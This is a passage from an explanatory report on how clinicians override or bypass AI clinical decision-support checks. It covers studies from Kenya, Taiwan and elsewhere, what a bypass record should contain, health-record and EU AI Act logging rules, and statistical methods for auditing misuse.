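Testing before the launch exposed a fault that could have taught clinicians to click through warnings without reading them. If a red warning about one section appeared while the clinician was typing in the next, acknowledging it made the software check the unfinished section, which could bring up another red warning because the notes were incomplete. Engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering a check. Penda also relaxed the threshold for gaps in the patient's history, which had been producing too many red warnings.

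An early version showed nothing when the model had no concerns. Clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick.

There were good reasons to override some warnings. One clinician complained that the tool showed a red warning for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Another said it marked the treatment as incomplete when they gave a single immediate dose.

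Korom and colleagues had independent physicians review a sample of visits from both groups without telling them which group each visit came from. The table shows how often the physicians found a meaningful error, by the colour of the last check in that category.

| Last AI check | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
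| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Red warnings about diagnosis and treatment were associated with worse care. But in more than half of the visits that ended red for diagnosis, the physicians found no meaningful diagnostic error, so leaving the warning unresolved may often have been reasonable. For tests, care did not differ significantly by colour. A third of the visits with a green tick still had a treatment error.

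### Effects on errors and on patients

From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. The figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

In the first month, when most red warnings stayed red, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. This fits the idea that the tool helps only when clinicians act on it.

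About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered. Their reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely than others to seek care outside Penda (7.9% against 12.3%).

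OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who reviewed the visits. Those physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The physicians also based their judgments on the notes, without seeing the patients. By the end of the study, notes by clinicians with the tool were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 for the others. A clinician can clear some red warnings by typing in a missing finding, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. Korom and colleagues also had AI models rate the visits. The models generally found larger benefits than the physicians did, and the team acknowledges that this may be because clinicians had learned to write notes that satisfy an AI.

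Coaching and rankings also make the rate harder to interpret. A clinician who knows that managers will see their rate can lower it by following advice they disagree with or by rewording the notes, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean better care. The visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0, so clearing the warnings took extra time.

### A trial without the pressure

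A later randomised trial tested almost the same tool with no added incentive to follow it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

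Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. Neither difference was statistically significant. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

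Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They rated 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so a clinician who followed every red warning would sometimes do the wrong thing.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 232 of these were refusals, so in at least 484 the clinician had followed the advice fully or partly. Since most of the advice was sound, the most common failing was probably acting on only part of it, which a log with only "accepted" and "overridden" as options would not show.

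### The first version, used only on request

AI Consult began in February 2024 as a button that clinicians could press for advice. Korom and colleagues put its use at about 60% of visits. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed the system's logs in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* and found that use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. Use may have kept growing until the automatic version replaced the button in January 2025, which would explain part of the gap between the 47% and 60% figures.

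Clinicians often skipped the button when a case looked familiar or they felt confident. This was not a bypass, because pressing it was optional. But confidence is a poor guide to when advice would help. The baby with the stuffy nose looked like a routine cold, so a clinician who had to press a button for advice might well not have done so.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had pressed the button to use the tool. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in the notes. Many of those visits had no safety problem to fix, but in 362 the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice. Yet Obong’o and colleagues found that 99.5% of the ratings clinicians had given the tool's answers were positive.

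The same safety review reported that clinicians acted on 22% of the helpful advice and 58% of the harmful advice, but the two percentages measure different things. The 58% is the share of 115 harmful recommendations that appeared at least partly in the final notes, and the 22% appears to be the share of risky plans that the advice made at least partly safer.

When the researchers rechecked the recommendations rated as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. Following that advice meant leaving the notes unchanged. The figures still suggest that clinicians weren't good at telling bad advice from good, but they don't show that clinicians preferred the bad advice.

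### Other AI tools

The largest count of responses to AI warnings outside Kenya comes from a Taiwanese hospital. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers 438,558 prescriptions that 44 doctors wrote there through 2023. The machine-learning tool MedGuard flagged 10,006 of them, mostly because a drug had no matching diagnosis in the record, and suggested diagnoses to add.

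Two other studies tested clinicians on stored images and videos rather than during live care. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images and could change their diagnosis after seeing the AI's. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners assessed videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer.

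| Study | Setting | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Live | Visits left in red, after coaching | 20% |
| Agweyu and colleagues, trial | Live | Red warnings that the clinician did not follow at all | 23% |
| Agweyu and colleagues, safety review | Live, on request | Visits in which the clinician changed nothing after the advice | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | Live | Flagged prescriptions for which the doctor rejected every suggestion | 43% |
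| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases* | Simulation | Disagreements in which the clinician rejected the AI's diagnosis | 21% |
| *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy* | Simulation | Decisions that went against correct AI advice | 16% |

The live rates are mostly lower than the 49% to 96% for older drug alerts, but the different definitions make this a loose comparison.

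In Taiwan, the rejection rate rose from 28% to 49% during the year and then levelled off. This could be alert fatigue, but the later figures describe a different group, because the number of doctors using the tool grew from 17 to 44 and new departments joined as late as September. Rejection rates ranged from about 3% in ophthalmology to 100% in rheumatology and surgery. Accepting a suggestion often meant only adding a missing diagnosis to the record, so many rejections were probably harmless. Some of the researchers work for AESOP Technology, which developed MedGuard.

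In the image tests, researchers knew the correct answer, so they could check whether clinicians were right to reject the AI's diagnosis. In the ear study, clinicians rejected it in 104 of 499 disagreements and were right in only 33 of those, or 32%. When they accepted it, they were right 96% of the time. Professors rejected it more often than trainees did (34% of disagreements, against 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior ones), but were wrong in more than half of those cases. These results come from one accurate tool and a fixed set of images. A clinician with a real patient may have information that the model lacks, such as that the patient can't keep tablets down.

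*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) used a formula to calculate override rates for AI diagnoses, rather than observing clinicians. The researchers ran a language model on 6,689 hospital records from 2001 to 2012, and the formula classed each diagnosis as "accepted" or "overridden". The override rate fell from 87.64% to 33.29% because they adjusted the formula. The paper suggests that clear confidence scores can win clinicians' trust, but no clinician in the study saw a score or overrode a diagnosis.

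The formula combines the model's confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the one in the hospital's records, and the length of its answer. For a diagnosis that the model has explained moderately well, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the diagnosis counts as accepted if the total is at least 0.65. A confidence score of 0.9, a similarity of 0.1 and a length score of 1 give 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.67, so a diagnosis that hardly resembled the recorded one would count as accepted because the model was confident. The formula couldn't be used in this form for a new patient, who has no final diagnosis to compare with. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the formula's results with physicians' real-time decisions in future studies.

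## What should the record of a bypass contain?

The record of a bypass should let someone who wasn't there work out what the staff member knew, what the AI check would have added, and what happened to the patient. Logs often don't contain enough information for this. In the Kenyan clinics, the software at first didn't record whether clinicians had acknowledged a red warning, so nobody can tell whether the clinician treating the infant who died saw one.

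The table lists the fields a record needs, filled in for the earlier invented example of the vomiting patient who was already taking olanzapine.

| Field | Question it answers | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | How can a reviewer find this event in other logs? | BP-004417 |
| Person | Who can explain what happened? | Nurse, staff number 20418 |
| Role | Did this person have the authority to use the bypass? | Registered nurse, permanent staff |
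| Patient | Who may need watching? | Patient 7731 |
| Time | How long did the patient wait? | Order selected 22:10:00; bypass 22:18:30; drawer open 22:18:47 |
| Place | Does one ward or cabinet have a problem? | Ward 6, cabinet 2 |
| Action | What went ahead without the check? | Removal of one 10 mg dose of metoclopramide |
| Reason code | Why did the nurse go ahead? | AI did not answer |
| State of the AI | Was it working? | Running, but this check was late; three other late checks in the previous five minutes |
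| Model version | Which model should have answered? | Drug check 4.2 |
| AI output | What did the nurse see, and what would she have seen? | Nothing before the drawer opened; at 22:30:00, a warning about olanzapine |
| Fallback check | What took the AI's place? | Fixed rules found nothing; nurse read eight drugs and found nothing |
| Second person | Did anyone else check? | None; hospital policy doesn't ask for one for this drug |
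| Return to normal | When did the protection resume? | Bypass ended 22:19:02; AI answering on time from 22:31 |
| Linked order | Had a doctor prescribed the drug? | Order 88213, signed 22:07 |
| Outcome | What happened to the patient? | Dose given 22:21; doctor changed the drug 22:36; no restlessness or spasms by 06:00 |

The nurse supplies only two of these entries, by confirming the reason and tapping "Nothing found". The software can fill in nearly all the others, and a pharmacist adds the outcome. A longer form would keep the nurse from the patient and encourage careless answers.

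A reviewer can check some fields against others. The nurse enters the reason code, while the server supplies the state of the AI. If a nurse chooses "AI did not answer" but the server sent an answer after two seconds, the reviewer should ask why. The cabinet may have lost its network connection.

The record needs several timestamps, because a single entry of 22:18:30 doesn't show whether the nurse waited eight minutes or went straight to the bypass. It also needs the time the AI recovered. If a ward is still bypassing the check an hour after that, the outage no longer explains it.

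No field should stay blank. An empty "second person" field could mean that the policy didn't require a witness, that the nurse couldn't find one, or that the software failed to save the name.

### Linking the bypass to an order

A count of bypasses means little if reviewers can't connect each one to a doctor's order. Drug Topics, a pharmacy news site, describes a 2022 conference poster about drug cabinets in a five-hospital health system. Cabinet overrides made up only 0.78% of removals there in the first quarter of the financial year, but staff had linked just 32.5% of those overrides to an order.

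An override can be unlinked even when a doctor prescribed the drug. The doctor may have given a spoken instruction and forgotten to enter the order later, or entered it without anyone linking it to the override. A reviewer can't distinguish these cases from a nurse taking the wrong drug by looking at the log. For controlled drugs, where a missing order could also point to theft, the linking rate was slightly lower, at 30.9%.

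The health system gave managers a dashboard and nurses an end-of-shift checklist. It set targets for the share of overrides with an order attached: 40% by the end of the third quarter, 50% by the end of the fourth, and 75% from the following year. Even at 75%, about 20 of the 78 overrides would have no order attached.

Dashboards can also have faults. A ten-hospital group in Florida switched its override dashboard from cabinet data to patient record data, because only the record showed which overrides had an order. When staff reviewed unlinked overrides in 2026, they found that the figures on the screen didn't match the exported ones. They also had to improve the filters before they could see which drugs and cabinets accounted for most of the missing links.

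An AI gate should do much better than these cabinets, because it usually checks an order that already exists. The software can automatically copy the order number into the bypass record and compare the drug with the order. At Vanderbilt, this comparison would have shown that the vecuronium taken from the cabinet didn't match the order for midazolam, though perhaps too late to help the patient.

### Storing the answer that nobody saw

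A reviewer needs the AI's answer to judge what was lost by a bypass, even if the answer arrived after the nurse had gone. The Kenyan clinics stored such answers in shadow mode, and an AI gate that keeps checking after a bypass can store them too.

If the model never answers, the hospital can run the check again later, but only on the information available at the time of the bypass. If the doctor had started olanzapine the next morning, a check against the new drug list would warn of a danger that didn't exist when the nurse opened the drawer.

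*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to preserve that information. The system checks actions that an AI assistant proposes, such as placing a patient in a nursing facility. Before judging an action, it saves a time-stamped snapshot of the patient's data, and it records which versions of the hospital's rules it applied. It has been run only on stored hospital records, not in live care.

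A bypass record could include the same kind of snapshot and the model version, since a newer model might answer differently. Even the same version of a generative model may give a different answer the second time, so the record should label a repeated check as a repeat.

The fallback field lets the reviewer estimate the harm from bypasses more fairly. At the invented hospital, the AI would have caught about six dangerous orders a month among those that bypassed it. If the nurses caught half of those by reading the drug list themselves, only about three got through. Without the fallback field, a reviewer would count all six.

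A stored warning also does not prove a mistake, as the reviews of the Kenyan visits showed, so a clinician still has to judge each case.

### What the health-record standards cover

Existing standards cover the basic facts of a bypass but very little about the AI. HL7, an organisation that writes widely used standards for exchanging health data, publishes a model of the functions a record system should have. The model requires the system to create an audit entry every time someone uses break-the-glass access. The entry must identify the organisation, the user if known, the system, the event, the date and time, the location and the reason.

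A hospital that copied this list for an AI gate would need to add to it. The requirement applies only to successful access, but abandoned attempts are informative too. In Porto, researchers could tell that the warning sometimes changed what people did because the system logged those who backed out. HL7 also defines the location as a network address, which identifies a device but may not identify the ward if a nurse confirms a bypass on a phone.

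Software can exchange these entries in a format called AuditEvent, part of FHIR, the HL7 standard that newer health software uses to share data. An AuditEvent has fields for the type of event, the time, whether the action succeeded, the people and systems involved, their purpose, the system that reported the event, and the patient or records concerned. A cabinet could use it to send bypass records to the hospital's central log. The fallback check and the AI's late answer would have to go in as additional details, and the cabinet maker, the AI developer and the hospital would need to agree on names for them.

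HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still at the trial stage, requires any data that an AI has produced or changed to carry the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). The code doesn't indicate how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the data. Those details can go in an optional attachment called Provenance, which can record the model and its version, the prompt, the patient data the model used and the person who checked the result.

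This label can't show that a bypass took place, because an order that skipped the AI carries no label and an order that the AI checked and left unchanged may also lack one. Missing Provenance doesn't show a bypass either, and HL7 tells software not to conclude from it that AI was uninvolved. A bypass therefore needs its own record. The late warning about olanzapine would carry the label, and its Provenance could store the model version and the drug list that the model had read.

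### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Many clinical tools count as high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by both the developer and the organisation using it. The article specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, so it sets no required fields for the log of a hospital's drug check.

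Article 19 requires developers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of organisations that use the AI, such as hospitals. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives a minimum of six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone these three articles, without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. According to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, this covers medical software that needs outside certification. For high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, which include emergency triage, the date is 2 December 2027. *The EU AI Act*, the compliance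 guide for healthcare facilities published a month before the amendment, gives the old date of August 2026.

Tools already in use on those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could affect public hospitals.

The amendment also allows the Commission to limit the developer's duties under Articles 12 and 19 where product law, such as the rules for medical devices, already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details. This power doesn't extend to Article 26, so hospitals would still have to keep whatever logs their AI generates.

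A hospital could meet all these duties and still have no useful record of a bypass. The Act covers logs that the AI system generates, and when a check stalls, those logs may contain only a request with no answer. The cabinet's log contains the reason for the bypass, the fallback check and the time the drawer opened. The hospital therefore has to keep both sets of logs and match them by order number.

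Six months of logs may also be too little to learn from. The Veterans Affairs study that found fewer overrides after one-to-one teaching used 14 months of cabinet records.

More detailed rules are being drafted. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that an international standard on AI system logging had reached its final draft and a European one had gone out for comment. In the meantime, a non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, suggests giving each record a unique identifier and noting the context in which the system created it. One of the guide's examples is an AI for insulin delivery.

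### Where the log can be wrong

Some workarounds leave no entry, and others leave a false one. Scanning a spare copy of a patient's barcode creates the same entry as scanning the wristband. If a nurse takes out a drug under another patient's name, the log attaches the removal to the wrong patient, and a late AI warning about it would go to the wrong bedside.

Recorded times can also mislead. The log shows when the drawer opened, but the recorded time of the dose often depends on when the nurse typed it in. The cabinet, the AI server and the patient record may also each have their own clock. If the cabinet's clock is a minute slow, a warning that arrived 30 seconds after the drawer opened will appear to have arrived 90 seconds after. If it is a minute fast, the warning will appear to have come first, and the nurse will seem to have ignored it. Hospitals can prevent these clock errors by setting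 all three clocks from the same source.

The reason a user records may just be the easiest option on the list. One user in Porto gave the same reason for all 131 of their accesses to genetic reports.

According to the review *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, clinicians and researchers have to interpret log entries and verify that their conclusions match what people really did, and direct observation is the gold standard for this. Of the 102 studies covered by *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, 40 relied on measures supplied by the software vendor. A hospital that buys a ready-made bypass dashboard should find out exactly what the vendor counts, for example whether pressing the button twice for one drug counts as one bypass or two.

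Before relying on its log, a hospital can create a simulated patient, carry out a bypass and look for the resulting entries. A research team in Massachusetts had to do something similar to find out which log code meant that the system had sent an alert. The hospital could then have someone watch 100 real orders go through the gate and compare their notes with the log. If the observer saw eight orders go ahead without the AI and the log showed five, the bypass rate among those orders would be 8%, not 5%.

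### Protecting the record from changes

People may want to change a record after a patient has come to harm, and some of them will have the access to do it. AESIA's guide therefore lists integrity, meaning that records are complete and free of unauthorised changes, among the principles of record-keeping.

The ledger designed by Wu and colleagues protects its entries by storing in each one a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the entry before it. Suppose someone changes the reason in entry 1 from "AI did not answer" to "Patient can't wait". The hash of entry 1 no longer matches the copy in entry 2. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite entry 2 and every entry after it. The system also signs each entry, so a reviewer can check which component wrote it.

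Wu and colleagues describe the result as tamper-evident, not immutable. Checking the chain reveals later edits, but the chain alone can't stop someone with privileged access from deleting the most recent entries. A hospital could guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outside organisation every hour. If someone later shortened or replaced the log, it would not match the hashes held there.

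An honest mistake, such as a nurse choosing the wrong reason, should be corrected with a new entry that refers to the old one, and both should stay readable. A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false from the start, because it protects entries from later changes whether or not they are accurate.

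## How can misuse be told apart from justified use?

A high bypass rate can mean that the AI is slow or inaccurate, that the ward is busy, that a rule in the software is faulty, or that somebody is careless. The rate alone doesn't show which of these is the cause, so the hospital has to look at where the bypasses come from.

| Likely cause | Where the bypasses come from | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
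| Slow or inaccurate AI | Every ward, starting on about the same date | Response times and the model version |
| Busy ward | Most of the staff on one ward, at the same hours | The number of patients per nurse |
| Faulty rule | One drug or one type of patient, whoever is on duty | Why the gate treats those orders differently |
| Careless user | One person, while colleagues with similar patients and shifts bypass far less | That person's cases, one by one |

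Patterns of bypass use can be misleading. A nurse who bypasses the AI often may look careless but may always work nights, when the hospital updates its servers and the AI is slow. To determine whether a particular bypass was justified, a clinician needs to read the case afterwards and judge the decision, a process called an appropriateness review.

The reviewer should judge a bypass by what the nurse could have known at the time. In the earlier example, the nurse waited eight minutes for the AI, read the drug list and then gave metoclopramide to a patient on olanzapine. Her bypass was justified, even though the AI later found a danger. A nurse who skips a working check because she finds it annoying has misused the bypass, even if the patient comes to no harm.

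The drug's name isn't enough to show whether an override was justified either. ISMP includes comfort medicines for "intractable vomiting" among those that hospitals may allow staff to take on override. Metoclopramide could therefore be justified for a patient who can't stop vomiting but not for one who vomited once, an hour ago, and the log would look the same for both.

### How many overrides are justified?

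Most reviews of whether overrides were appropriate have covered older drug alerts, where the clinician saw a warning and rejected it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, in which reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The share depended heavily on the type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate, lowest and highest study |
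|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0% to 84% |
| Patient's age | 14% to 57% |

These ranges come from the review's list of individual studies, because its summary figures for allergies, interactions and kidney function don't match that list.

Clinicians were usually right to override allergy and duplicate alerts, and Poly and colleagues suggest that hospitals revise those alerts first. For kidney function and drug interaction alerts, the results vary so much that a hospital has to review its own cases instead of relying on another hospital's figure.

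The drug reviewers in these studies mostly agreed with one another, with agreement scores of 0.79 to 0.97. The physicians who judged whole visits to the Kenyan clinics scored 0.29 at best. The drug reviewers had an easier task because they applied written criteria to one decision at a time. A hospital that wants consistent reviews of bypasses should write down its criteria first.

Some overrides look appropriate only because the clinician has promised to follow up. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed 496 overrides, eight by each of the 62 primary care providers in two Harvard-affiliated networks who overrode interaction alerts most often. They judged 338 (68%) appropriate. In 121 of those, the provider had chosen the reason "will monitor as recommended", but patients' charts showed that the provider ordered the test in time in only 43 (36%).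 For a patient on warfarin, that meant a clotting test within three weeks.

Across all reasons, providers did what they had intended in 214 of the 338 appropriate cases. If an override counts as justified only when the provider also followed through, the justified share falls from 68% to 43%. These providers were the heaviest users of the override, so the figures may be worse than for a typical provider.

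A bypass can also depend on a promise, such as a promise to watch the patient for muscle spasms. The software could remind staff to do this and record whether they did, which would give a reviewer more information than the reason code does.

In a more recent trial, clinicians gave mostly sensible reasons for overriding an alert, although nobody checked the overrides against the charts. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. It fired 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times (60%). They chose a specific reason for 661 of these overrides (89%), most often that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

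The alert appeared when the doctor opened the chart, so putting off the decision was often reasonable. One doctor typed, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". (BPA is the record system's name for such an alert.) Despite the overrides, the alert seems to have worked. In the trial as a whole, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw it got a treatment or test in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors did not. Some doctors apparently closed the alert and followed its advice later in the visit.

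Overrides of an AI may be justified less often than overrides of older alerts, many of which fired on simple rules that ignored most of what the doctor knew. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians were right only about a third of the time when they rejected an accurate AI's advice. The more accurate an AI is, the less likely a clinician who overrides it is to be right.

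### Review in layers

Hospitals can't review every bypass in depth, and some bypasses need review before the next monthly meeting. It makes sense to have three layers of review, each with a different purpose.

The quickest form of review is an instant alert to a pharmacist, used only for high-risk drugs and late AI warnings. The pharmacist's job is to find out whether the patient is safe, and nobody needs to decide at this point whether the nurse was right.

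The second layer is a daily review of individual cases, which ISMP recommends for cabinet overrides. The reviewer checks whether the override was appropriate, whether someone entered the order, and whether the nurse recorded giving the drug. Any override that fails the first two checks needs follow-up. Next-day review matters because the nurse will still remember why she couldn't wait, and the doctor can still enter a forgotten spoken order.

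ISMP also advises a monthly review of the totals by drug, by user and by location, which would let a hospital notice the patterns in the first table, such as a problem with one drug, a careless user or a busy ward. ISMP wants hospitals to use these reports to find out what gets in the way of pharmacists' reviews, as well as who overrides too much. Jung and colleagues found in the literature that the causes of cabinet overrides include queues at the cabinet, late prescriptions and confusion about which overrides the hospital allows, all of which a hospital can fix without disciplining anyone.

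A fair report compares the override rates of people who have the same role and similar patients, because rates vary with both. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an academic emergency department. Trainee doctors overrode 64% of them and senior faculty 56%. Doctors overrode 69% of alerts for the least sick patients and 57% for the sickest. A trainee who spends the week on minor cases will therefore have a higher rate than a professor in the resuscitation room, even if both make equally good decisions. The peer rankings that Penda Health sent its clinicians in Kenya would need to be adjusted for the same differences.

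Xie and colleagues suggest that managers track several measures together, including how many alerts each role receives, how quickly staff respond, and what happens to patients afterwards. For an AI gate, the most useful measure to track alongside the bypass rate is probably the AI's response time on the same ward.

### What rate is too high?

There seems to be no agreed limit on override rates. Said, Joosub and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, note that no national standard exists for these cabinets. *Medication Safety Metrics*, a 2021 newsletter from VUMC, the hospital where Vaught worked, lists the benchmark as "undefined, keep as low as possible", but sets a target of more than 95% for barcode scanning.

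Aiming for the lowest possible bypass rate is risky because staff can lower it by making patients wait or by using workarounds, neither of which shows up in the rate.

The Saudi hospital that Said and colleagues studied had an override rate of 1.9% on 13 cabinets over three months in 2022, well below its own limit of 5%. But when the researchers reviewed the 664 overrides individually, only three met every requirement. A third had no doctor's order, and almost another third relied on an undocumented spoken order. For 11%, the order wasn't urgent. In 5%, staff had made an error during the override that nobody had noticed.

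Most of these failures concerned missing or late records, so the hospital can't conclude that 661 overrides were misuse. Said and colleagues recommend a limit well below 5%. Only a limit under 1.9% would have exposed the problem, and it still wouldn't have shown that the main fault was the paperwork. The daily review of single cases would have revealed the paperwork fault in the first week.

A hospital can do better than a fixed limit by comparing each ward with its own normal rate. The usual tool is a control chart, which flags a rate that is too high to be a likely result of chance. If p is the normal bypass rate and n is the number of AI checks in the month, the limit is

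p + 3√(p(1−p)/n).

Suppose the normal bypass rate is 2% and a ward has 400 AI checks a month. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.007, so the limit is 0.02 + 3 × 0.007 = 0.041, or 4.1%. Since 4.1% of 400 is 16.4, the chart flags the ward at 17 bypasses. A ward with a normal rate would reach 17 by chance in about one month in 300, so a hospital with 25 such wards would get about one false flag a year.

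The limit depends strongly on the number of checks.

| Group | AI checks in the month | Bypasses expected at 2% | Flagged at |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 40 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Small ward | 100 | 2 | 7 |
| Ward | 400 | 8 | 17 |
| Ten wards together | 4,000 | 80 | 107 |

A fixed limit of 5% would be too loose for the ten wards, whose bypasses could rise from 80 to 200 without exceeding it. It would also be too strict for one person, who would exceed it with three bypasses in a month, as about 1 in 22 blameless people would by chance.

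The control chart detects only change, so if its norm comes from months when staff were already misusing the bypass, that misuse will look normal. The chart also assumes that bypasses happen independently, but many happen at once when the AI stalls. The hospital should therefore exclude declared downtime and check the AI's response times before asking a ward's staff for an explanation. If a ward's true bypass rate doubled to 4%, the chart would still fail to flag it in more than half of all months, because the ward would average only 16 bypasses a month.

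### Flags on individual staff

Statistics work much less well for individuals, because each person makes few decisions. Someone with 40 checks a month and a normal bypass rate of 2% will make four or more bypasses by chance in about 0.8% of months. In a hospital with 500 such staff, flagging everyone who reaches four would flag about four blameless people every month, and nearly 50 of the 500 at least once over a year.

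The chart would also miss people it should flag. Someone who bypasses 10% of checks, five times the norm, would reach four bypasses in only about 58% of months. A flag on one person is therefore a reason to read their cases, but is far too weak to support disciplinary action by itself.

Software that looks for suspicious single bypasses has a similar problem. If 20 of a hospital's 2,000 bypasses are misuse, a detector that catches 80% of the misuse and wrongly flags 5% of the justified bypasses would flag 16 cases of misuse and 99 justified bypasses.

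| | Misuse | Justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 99 | 115 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 1,881 | 1,885 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Only 16 of the 115 flags, or about 14%, are correct. The detector isn't especially bad, but justified bypasses outnumber misuse by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than the misuse does. For half its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of justified bypasses.

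The detector is still useful for choosing which cases to read. A random selection of 115 cases would contain about one misuse, while the flagged 115 contain 16. But a manager who treated every flag as proof would make 99 false accusations.

Hospitals already have trouble telling misuse from justified access to patient records. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *Get Your Workload in Order* that staff at Vanderbilt's medical centre open records about 1.8 million times on a normal workday. The monitoring software raises more than 30,000 alerts a day, and very few point to real violations. At one minute per alert, checking them all would take over 500 hours a day.

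### Random and risk-weighted audits

A hospital that can't review every bypass should review a random sample. This can reveal misuse that flags and complaints miss because nobody thought to look for it.

The rarer the misuse, the larger the sample needed to find it. If 2% of bypasses are misuse, the chance that n random cases are all justified is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 149. A reviewer who reads 149 random cases therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one case of misuse, provided that they recognise it. At three minutes a case, this takes about seven and a half hours. If misuse makes up only 1% of a large number of bypasses, the reviewer needs 299 cases.

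With a random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on low-risk drugs, so many hospitals will want to weight the sample by risk. Suppose 40 of the 132 daily bypasses at the hypothetical hospital involve high-risk drugs, and the reviewer has two hours, enough for 40 cases. If she reads only the high-risk ones, anyone who knows this can skip the check on routine drugs without risk of review. If she reads 30 high-risk cases and 10 of the other 92, all chosen at random, a high-risk bypass has a 75% chance of review and a routine one about 11%.

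The hospital has to correct for the weighting when it estimates the rate of misuse. Over 30 days, the reviewer reads 900 of 1,200 high-risk cases and finds 45 misuses, or 5%. She also reads 300 of 2,760 routine cases and finds three, or 1%. Applying these rates to all the cases gives an estimate of 60 misuses among the high-risk cases and about 28 among the routine ones, which is 88 out of 3,960, or about 2.2%. Dividing the 48 misuses she found by the 1,200 cases she read would give 4%, which is too high because she read a larger share of the high-risk cases.

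*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) shows how a hospital can choose which accesses to patient records to audit, and how severely to punish violations, when employees know they may be caught. In the model, the hospital announces its audit probabilities, and an employee who wants to break the rules then chooses the most rewarding target. The hospital announces the probabilities because a good audit plan should work even if everyone knows it.

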